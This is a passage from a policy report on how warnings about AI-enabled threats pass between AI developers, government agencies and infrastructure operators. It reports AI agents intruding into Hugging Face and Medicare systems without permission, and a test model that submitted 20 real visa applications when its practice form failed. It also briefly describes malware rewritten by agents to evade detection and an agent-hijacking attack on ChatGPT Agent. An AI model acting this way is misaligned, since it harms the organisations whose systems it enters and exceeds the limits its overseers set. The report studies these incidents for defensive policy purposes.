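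Defenders could do more with this report than with the one on GTG-1002. In one case, Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic named the malware they used and included a section for indicators. It also explained how they broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests to servers that tried to infect their phones and laptops. Microsoft had described this method in July, two months before Anthropic's report, so hotels that followed Microsoft's research could already have known about it.

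The same case shows why indicators of this kind may not last. The hackers had AI agents watch for any security product that detected their malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. A fingerprint of the old version would then be useless, however quickly a warning centre sent it out. A description of the hotel trick would stay useful for longer, because to get around it the hackers would have to find another way to reach their victims.

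In a second case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. After such a theft, every affected customer may need a warning. A developer that notices the theft can call the software company, but the customers then depend on that company to tell them. Elsewhere in the same investigation, an attacker used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner might have noticed the extra usage on its bill, while the developer could see what the attacker was doing with the key.

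Anthropic says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners in each case "where appropriate". Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and shared findings with partners, also "where appropriate". OpenAI is slightly more precise about a case involving Russian-speaking malware writers, in which it says it gave industry partners the relevant indicators. None of these statements shows how long partners waited for the information.

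Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. An X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic kept making claims that "cannot be verified". Outsiders mostly can't verify the account records, although Microsoft's earlier research on the hotel attacks gives some independent support. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, but it also had to admit that criminals and spies had used its product successfully.

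Some findings reach defenders only as statistics. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave some of the results to Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. A bank could use those results to plan next year's defences, but they wouldn't help it stop a particular intruder.

### When an AI agent breaks in by itself

In a misuse case, the developer has evidence about a customer, but when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone's permission, the evidence may be about the developer's own mistakes. The victim needs much the same information either way, including what the intruder reached and whether it still has access. The dates of two such cases are public and help show how long notification takes.

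The AI platform Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had records of what the intruders did on its network, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing, but neither set was enough alone. A centre that could ask every frontier developer to check its logs against the victim's might have shortened the nine-day delay.

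The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. Until officials know about an intrusion, they can't look for damage or decide whether to tell patients. The dates don't show whether detection or reporting was slow. If nobody noticed the access until early September, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter reporting rule.

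| Case | Clock starts | Who found out, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic detects it, mid-September 2025 | Authorities and affected organisations, during the investigation | Up to about 10 days |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic detects it, mid-September 2025 | The public, 13 November 2025 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's October 2025 cases | Previous quarter | The public, October 2025 | Up to about 3 months |
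| Anthropic's September 2026 cases | Anthropic disrupts them, December 2025 to August 2026 | The public, 10 September 2026 | Up to about 9 months |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | The public, from the victim, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI identifies its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare | Agent gains access, 18 June 2026 | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |

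The ten days for GTG-1002 aren't directly comparable with the 84 days for Medicare. The ten days are counted from when Anthropic noticed the hackers, who had already been at work for an unknown time, while the 84 days are counted from the access itself. Public delays matter less to victims who have already heard privately than to organisations that the developer didn't know were at risk.

### A warning about encryption

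On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, power companies and hospitals all depend on it, so the warning may have concerned almost every operator.

The AI companies had disclosed the weaknesses to the government privately. An American official wouldn't name them, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. The Financial Times identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company responded when Reuters asked about this, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*. Nobody has officially said when the companies found the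 weaknesses, so it isn't possible to measure how long the warning took.

At least one other company learned more than the public did. Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of internet traffic. He wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he couldn't yet give all the details, and he didn't say who had briefed Cloudflare. Eight companies, including Cloudflare, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, published a joint statement supporting the government's advice that night, but signing it doesn't prove that all of them had been told more than the public.

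#### What operators learned

The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. It told them to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist attacks from both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal encryption standards, gave similar advice to other public bodies and private companies, telling them to start with their most critical systems.

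The agencies also warned that hostile governments are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Messages a company sends today may therefore be read even if it upgrades its encryption in three years. Some devices also use encryption to check that their built-in software is genuine, and IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) relays the NSA's warning that these checks can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A power company would therefore want to ask about them before buying new controllers for its substations.

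The public statements left out which encryption methods were weak, how an attack would work and how much computing power it would need. Naming the methods would have shown every capable attacker where to look. Secrecy may not prevent attacks for long, though, because another developer's model could find the same weaknesses.

#### Two messages on one day

In a second statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The NSA had just called the threat "significant". The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't reconcile the two statements.

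Both statements could be true. A weakness that nobody can exploit for another two years isn't an immediate threat, but it matters for medical records that must stay private for decades. The agencies could have explained this in a sentence or two without revealing the flaw. Instead, operators had to decide whether to pay for urgent work or add the upgrade to next year's budget.

Operators also heard different things about RSA, one of the most common encryption methods. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected, but the Financial Times reported that the flaws didn't affect RSA. Prince may have been cautious, or he may have wanted to avoid hinting at the answer. An operator that could afford to replace only half of its systems this year would want to know whether RSA was affected before choosing which ones to replace.

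Britain's advice sounded less urgent. The NCSC told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to its existing timetable and finish their most important upgrades by 1 January 2031. It recommended a measured approach for most others. A company with power stations in both countries could reasonably have been unsure whether its American and British regulators were describing the same danger.

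#### The discovery that Anthropic published

Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published details of a different discovery by its models, a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic откри слабости в едни от най-сигурните технологии*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relays a BBC report that Anthropic had also shared these results with the US government. Outside experts agreed with the company that the attack wasn't practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

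The companies and the government thus sensibly made the less dangerous discovery public and kept the more dangerous one secret. But the timing was confusing, because operators read on Monday about a possible weakness in the newer encryption, and on Wednesday the government told them to adopt that encryption faster. Prince had to explain that his briefing concerned something else, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

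Rumours had circulated for days that AI companies had broken RSA. Experts criticised Anthropic for its initial silence, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*. The cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi said the advisory strengthened the case for upgrading but "does not justify panic". Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell to its lowest price in two years the day after the announcement. A partial warning can therefore do some damage, although complete silence would have left the rumours unanswered and operators less prepared.

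#### Did the warning help?

Within a day, on 3 December, Cloudflare moved its target for completing the change to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027. It also plans to make its critical suppliers protect company data in the same way by the end of 2027. But Cloudflare had heard the private briefing and had been preparing since 2019, and 73 percent of browser connections to its network already used the newer encryption. A small water company without the briefing or that preparation would need to find out which of its devices use older encryption, then wait for the manufacturers to supply replacements.

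The notice was fairly usable because it recommended a specific remedy that already existed. But it left out the vulnerability itself, so operators could not use it to check whether a particular system was at risk. The agencies probably could not safely have told the general public more. They could still have told more companies privately, especially makers of encryption products for power stations and hospitals, and they may have done so without announcing it.

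### The Five Eyes alarm of June 2026

Operators had received the Five Eyes' much broader warning about AI-powered attacks less than six months earlier. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of six agencies recommended that organisations disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, control who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The advice is good, but the agencies conceded that none of it was new. They named no attacker, model or flaw, and set no deadline.

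The encryption notice was more useful to an engineer than the June statement. With the notice, the head of security at a water company could ask a supplier whether a particular pump controller supported the newer encryption, and refuse to buy it if it didn't. She couldn't have used the June statement to decide which pump to worry about first, but she could have cited it to her board, which might have been valuable if the board had been refusing to pay for basic security.

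The broader warning was easier to share. There was no secret source or unfixed weakness to protect, so six agencies in five countries could agree on one text. The December notice dealt with a real discovery, and British and American officials described its urgency differently within a day.

### Why biological warnings are harder

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes cases of biological misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls this the industry's first known admission of its kind and states that scientific researchers had used the company's models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's term, "biological misuse", is broader, and the newspaper's wording doesn't establish that anyone produced a weapon.

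With so few real cases, nearly every alarm will be false. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, and 100 of them want to make a biological weapon. If its classifier caught 99 percent of those people and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones, so about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. These figures are invented, and the true number of dangerous users may be far smaller. A developer that sent every flagged account to the police would overwhelm them with reports about innocent people such as students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

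Warnings about hacking are easier to check than warnings about biological attacks. When Anthropic suspected that GTG-1002 had entered a company's network, the company could look for the intruder. A person planning a biological attack has no victim yet, so only the police can check the warning. A mistake is also more serious for the person suspected, because the police may search a scientist's home over ordinary research.

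Governments have information that would help developers tell these cases apart, but much of it is secret. An agency might know which questions indicate a serious attempt rather than curiosity. Giving a developer a list of those questions would also reveal which obstacles the agency's experts consider hardest to overcome, and perhaps which group it was watching. Without the list, the developer may block harmless research and still miss a serious attempt.

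The details of a biological warning can be dangerous even if they come from an unclassified source. An account of what a suspect asked, and why it alarmed an expert, might help the next person ask better questions, whereas a reader would learn almost nothing about how to hack a bank from a network address. The NSA avoided a similar problem in the encryption notice because it could recommend the remedy without describing the flaw. For biological threats, developers can improve their filters, but there is no equivalent of an upgrade that protects everyone who installs it.

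Governments and developers have made more progress with testing. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which includes attempts to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers can tell the company privately which safeguard failed, without publishing the questions they used.

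The best public example of this kind of test is from 2025, when CAISI found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the person on other websites. CAISI first thought the weaknesses were harmless, but when it combined them with a trick that hijacks AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. A company that receives a report like this can fix the specific weaknesses it describes.

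Testing can't identify a dangerous user, so developers still need a way to pass on warnings about people. It would probably be safest to give each recipient only part of the information. When the law allows it, the developer could give the police the user's identity and a short description of the concern. A few cleared government scientists could read the conversation. Other developers could receive a technical indicator for recognising the account, but not the conversation. They would have to trust the scientists' judgement that the account was dangerous, because they couldn't safely see the conversation themselves.

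## Who is responsible for AI warnings now?

By December 2026 the US government had divided responsibility for warning AI developers and infrastructure operators about AI threats among several bodies, most of them new. Responsibility is clearest for software flaws, which are handled by a Treasury-led clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The NSA has orders to help developers protect their models from theft and distillation, but outsiders can't easily tell what it has done. A White House task force wants developers to report incidents immediately, but in November it was still working out how they would do so. None of these bodies has public orders to warn one developer about a dangerous user whom another has found.

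### The centre that the government promised

In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. A bank and a hospital that used the same model could then learn about a weakness in it from one place.

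In February 2026, the plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The official, Nick Andersen, then ran CISA's cybersecurity division. He had no launch date, and he sensibly didn't want the centre to duplicate groups that companies already ran. The government doesn't appear to have opened the centre since.

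A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced its opening in Florida in October 2025. The organisation appears to be separate from the government's plan, so the shared name could confuse companies if an official AI-ISAC ever opens.

An older channel formally exists. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its group for working with companies. The playbook explains how they can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, which legal protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. It could help a company whose chatbot had leaked customers' files decide what to send and to whom, but it is less help when a chatbot is working normally and a user wants to make a poison. CISA wrote the playbook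 before the agency lost about a third of its staff and before the 2015 Act, which protects much of this sharing, began to lapse.

### Software flaws

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and any AI companies and operators that wanted to take part. The clearinghouse's job is to find and confirm weaknesses in software, get the most important ones fixed first, and keep participants from duplicating each other's scans.

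The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE and said it had begun taking in and ranking weaknesses. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, seems to describe the same body under a different name. Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, said developers of open-source models were included but didn't name any.

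If an AI model finds a flaw in software that controls pumps at hundreds of water companies, the model's developer can report it to GOLD EAGLE, which checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. GOLD EAGLE then discloses the flaw through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Once the manufacturer has written a patch, GOLD EAGLE is supposed to help get it to the water companies quickly.

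The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is less suited to threats from particular people. If a developer caught a criminal using its model to look for a software flaw, GOLD EAGLE could speed up the patch, but the order doesn't require it to identify the criminal's intended targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the clearinghouse deals with AI-related "vulnerabilities and threats", but the text of the order covers only software vulnerabilities.

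The experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises for the clearinghouse overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. At its launch, companies didn't know how to join or how the government would protect what they reported, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). That protection matters because a list of unfixed flaws in American infrastructure would be very valuable to a foreign spy agency. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

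Fast patching carries risks. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, blames a series of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies on patches for weaknesses that AI had found. It doesn't connect the outages with GOLD EAGLE. But an operator worried about similar outages may spend a week testing the next patch, which gives attackers another week to exploit the weakness. In November, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which large operators formed in February, stressed careful testing and staged rollouts, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*.

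It isn't clear whether the December warning about encryption went through GOLD EAGLE. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the official joint statement without the Treasury. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the eight companies that signed the industry's statement, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The companies that found the weaknesses may have gone straight to the NSA, which sets the rules for encryption on the most sensitive government networks.

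### Theft and distillation

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). The White House had already promised in April, in NSTM-4, to tell AI companies who was distilling their models. Section 4(c) of the new memorandum assigned similar work to the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help protect the most advanced American AI. They were to work through the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023.

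The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence;
- testing AI systems' defences together;
- helping companies to vet their staff;
- research on security that companies can't do alone;
- protecting data centres;
- technical support like the kind that military suppliers receive.

This might open the NSA's security services to developers without defence contracts. Official help with vetting might also reveal a job applicant's undisclosed ties to a foreign government, which a company can't normally find out.

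But every item on the list is optional. Section 4(c) doesn't require the officials to announce the partnerships, name the companies or report on progress, so an outsider can't easily find out whether they met the deadline. The September advisory on distillation appeared within the 120 days and shows that the NSA was working on the problem, but it was a public bulletin that the NSA could have written without any partnership. The AI Security Center is also part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future was undecided as the NSA prepared to reorganise in October.

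NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year at a time, and one suggested reason is "threat intelligence sharing". A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore keep a contract to exchange threat information, but only if an agency head thought the contract worth defending to the White House.

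### Testing new models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells developers about weaknesses in their products. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. CAISI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent are an example of the arrangement working well.

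Executive Order 14409 added a second kind of testing, led by the NSA. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These might include a power company, which would get an unusually early warning because it could use the model to find security flaws in its own network before criminals had anything as capable. But in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A small utility therefore can't look up how to become a trusted partner.

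The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. CAISI examines biological risks, and NIST's AI consortium has a group on chemical and biological security. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, that group shares approaches to measurement and evaluation. Its work could help a developer write a better test, but the group has no role in telling the developer about a suspect.

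### Reporting incidents

Trump announced the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The group has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks. The report's subjects include biosecurity, the water supply and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

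The Force soon had a case to deal with. Anthropic had asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

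The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including those during model training.

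The Force's "must" goes further than the law does. Its members are advisers, and under its reported charter they are to examine whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This requirement is narrow, and covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

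At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting. According to CNA, the government wants them because AI companies had often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. Even if a developer immediately told Washington that its agent had got into a bank's network, somebody would still have to tell the bank, and then ask other developers whether their agents had been there too. The public accounts of Michael's work don't mention who would do this.

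In early December the Force met the AI companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Auditors might find incidents that a company had failed to report, but they mainly examine the company's own models, so they may learn nothing about a foreign group preparing to steal them.

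On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a separate task force that includes the FBI. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bracewell, lists the task force's six functions, which include setting priorities for prosecutors, keeping investigations from conflicting and acting as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Warning victims is not one of the six. The task force could still speed up warnings by quickly deciding whether telling a developer would damage a case.

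### CISA on the sidelines

CISA was not part of the Super Intelligence Force when Trump announced it, Geller reported the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), and it was still not included in November. CISA had already played a secondary role in the government's response after Anthropic's Mythos model proved capable of carrying out cyber attacks in spring 2026, two people told Axios in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

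The agency still has some role in AI work. It helps run GOLD EAGLE and co-wrote both the September advisory and the October practices. But if the Force leaves CISA out when it designs its reporting process for operators, an operator under attack may have to explain the same break-in to two parts of the government.

CISA also has fewer staff to handle warnings. About 1,000 employees, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term, and the losses continued through 2025. They included key experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although Andersen insisted that the agency was ready for its part in the June order. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA has since added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects more than 400 others in the coming months. Together they would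 roughly match the 600 that the homeland security secretary thought it needed in June. The total doesn't show how many of them understand AI, and about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance in September.

The White House office that coordinates cyber policy has also changed leaders. Cairncross, who carried out the June order and helped to launch GOLD EAGLE, left in November. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Kirsten Davies of the Defense Department would be acting director, but Clayton later took the acting role while Davies waited for Senate confirmation. The White House is reorganising its structure for cyber policy and operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

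Clayton's combination of posts could help with an urgent warning. If the NSA refused to release a version of a report that a developer could read, the dispute could reach him, and he would already know the developer's executives. However, the arrangement depends on him alone, and he is very busy.

### What the companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the main industry channel for AI warnings. All six companies then in the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed it by March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as an attempt to break into a developer's systems; and capabilities of concern, meaning signs that a model could help cause large-scale harm. The companies were most interested in information about serious cyber attacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

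The agreement works well for jailbreaks. If OpenAI finds a phrase that gets past its safeguards, Anthropic can try the same phrase on Claude the same day, and neither company has to mention a customer. Warnings about distillation are harder to share because the useful evidence is about accounts, and members have reportedly been reluctant to disclose it for fear of antitrust law.

Companies outside the Forum may receive no warnings. Elon Musk's xAI wasn't one of the original signatories, although the September advisory lists its Grok models among those that Chinese companies copied. Resellers and small application companies aren't members either, and some of them handle the accounts that distillers use. Infrastructure operators have their own ISACs and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, but these groups can't see what an attacker typed into a chatbot. Another industry exchange, SAFE,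 was a proposal as of August 2026.

### Britain, Europe and China

Britain also divides the work, but among fewer bodies. The AI Security Institute tests models, the National Cyber Security Centre handles cyber attacks, and MI5's new centre ranks the dangers. This arrangement is limited in practice because most frontier developers are American. The institute can warn a developer's London office about a weakness, but the people who can change the model or move its weights may be in California.

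The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a model's weights may not qualify if nobody has used them yet.

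A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within these times after they learn of the incident:

| Type of incident | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
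| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Five days is quick for a regulator trying to understand a theft, but the thieves could finish copying the weights within the first hour. The AI Office also isn't an intelligence service, so it would have little chance of learning about an attack in advance, even if two earlier reports might let it notice that the same group had attacked two developers.

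The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. It could be useful if an AI agent escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese hospitals, or the reverse. It would be an odd place to report distillation, since American agencies think the Chinese government probably already knew about the campaigns.

### Where warnings can get lost

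The table rates each channel on the four tests of a good warning. The ratings are judgements based on what each body has published or been told to do, and several could change quickly.

| Channel | What it handles | Timely? | Specific? | Lawful to share? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI-ISAC | AI security threats | Apparently not operating | – | – | – |
| CISA's AI playbook | Incidents and flaws in AI systems | If companies volunteer quickly | Yes, if the report is detailed | Mostly, while the 2015 Act lasts | By security teams |
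| GOLD EAGLE | Software flaws | Designed to be | Yes | Probably; details were unclear at launch | Yes, once there is a patch |
| NSA partnerships under NSPM-11 | Theft, distillation | Unknown | Could be very specific | After the agency agrees to release it | By companies that join |
| CAISI | Flaws and dangerous abilities in models | Often before release | Yes | Yes, by agreement | By the developer it tests |
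| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents, attacks on operators | Wants immediate reports | Not settled | Not settled | Not yet |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous abilities | Can be | On methods more than on users | Limited by antitrust and privacy law | By members |
| Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute | Cyber attacks; flaws in models | Can be | Yes | Usually | By victims and developers |
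| EU AI Act reports | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | Required | By regulators more than victims |
| US–China channel | Incidents | Untested | Untested | For governments to decide | By governments |

No channel clearly covers a dangerous user who moves between developers, and this is the most worrying gap. If Anthropic bans someone for asking how to grow a pathogen, that person can open an account with another developer the same day. The Forum's agreement covers biological threats in general, but privacy law may stop Anthropic from sharing the conversation.

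Insider threats are a second gap. The NSA's partnerships might include help with vetting, but vetting an engineer at hiring won't reveal a job offer from a Chinese start-up two years later.

An operator may also not receive a warning that a developer already has. For example, OpenAI might see a user asking its model to write an attack on a particular hospital's network. It could call the hospital, but if nobody answers or the hospital has no security staff, it isn't obvious whether OpenAI should next contact CISA, the FBI, the health sector's ISAC or the Super Intelligence Force.

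Misuse is even harder to detect when anyone can download a model's weights. Somebody who runs the model on their own computer has no account for a developer to monitor, so the first sign of misuse may be the attack itself. GOLD EAGLE can help fix software that a cyberattacker would exploit, but to detect a biological plot the authorities would have to depend on luck, an informant or a laboratory supplier who noticed something suspicious.

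## Why might companies and agencies hold information back?

A company that shares a warning bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to other companies, including its rivals. The warning may also give evidence to a government that can punish the company. Agencies risk losing a source or spoiling an investigation, and they get little credit for preventing a theft. In June 2026, Amazon told American officials about a weakness in one of Anthropic's models. About a day later, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

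### What each side could lose

If a developer finds an intruder in the system that stores its model weights and tells the FBI, a regulator may hear about it too. Customers with data on the same system may sue, and a rival may offer them something safer. The law protects some reports from lawsuits and regulators but can't prevent embarrassment, which matters to a company that wants to sell shares, as Anthropic did in June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already filed paperwork for a stock market listing by then. But if the developer says nothing, the intruder's next victim suffers for lack of a warning.

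Officials also have reasons to stay quiet. An NSA officer who releases a detail that exposes an intercept may personally take the blame, and the agency may lose years of intelligence. If she holds the detail back and thieves steal the model, people outside the agency may never learn that it could have sent a warning. False alarms are embarrassing too, as the Illinois fusion centre found when it blamed Russian hackers for a broken water pump. The NSA spies by exploiting software flaws, so it may want to keep secret a flaw that a developer would want to fix.

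### Five firms with one warning each

In an illustrative model with invented numbers, five AI firms each hold one warning that the others lack. Sharing a warning leaves the sender 3 units worse off, through lawyers' time and the risk of embarrassment, and each of the other four firms 2 units better off. The other firms gain 8 in total, so the net gain is 5. But the sender gets none of that 8, so each firm does better by keeping quiet, and nobody shares. If all five shared, each would gain 8 from the others' warnings and lose 3 by sending its own, ending up 5 better off.

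Now suppose that only firms that contribute a warning receive any. A firm that expects the other four to contribute gains 5 by joining them and nothing by staying out, so it joins. But this rule doesn't get the exchange started, because a firm that contributes alone loses 3, and a firm with one partner loses 1. A firm needs at least two partners to gain, so somebody has to persuade three firms to join at the same time.

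The table shows what happens if the cost of sharing changes.

| Cost to the sender | Overall gain from one warning | Does a firm share unprompted? | Each firm's gain if all five contribute | Partners a firm needs before contributing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | No | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | No | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | No | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | −1 | No | −1 | It never pays |

Standard forms and better legal protection could reduce the work and legal risk of sharing. That would increase the gain from sharing and make it easier to start an exchange, but a firm that could receive warnings without contributing would still prefer not to share its own. It would share unprompted only if it got something in return. In practice it might, because a few developers deal with each other for years and can return favours. The model leaves this out.

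The rule that only contributors receive warnings has drawbacks. A firm that hasn't noticed any threats has nothing to contribute, and without warnings its models are easier to steal. Firms might also submit worthless reports to keep receiving warnings. If a warning is about someone trying to make a pathogen, withholding it from a firm would also endanger the public.

Economists have reached similar conclusions with fuller models. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, models firms that choose both how much to spend on security and whether to share information. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, but without some incentive, firms break the agreement and rely on the others' spending. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), by Gal-Or and Ghose, models firms that compete for customers,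 and finds that sharing is more valuable when customers can easily switch between the firms' products. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose customers can often switch from one model to another. But both papers are theoretical, and they mainly consider firms' dealings with each other rather than with a government that might punish them.

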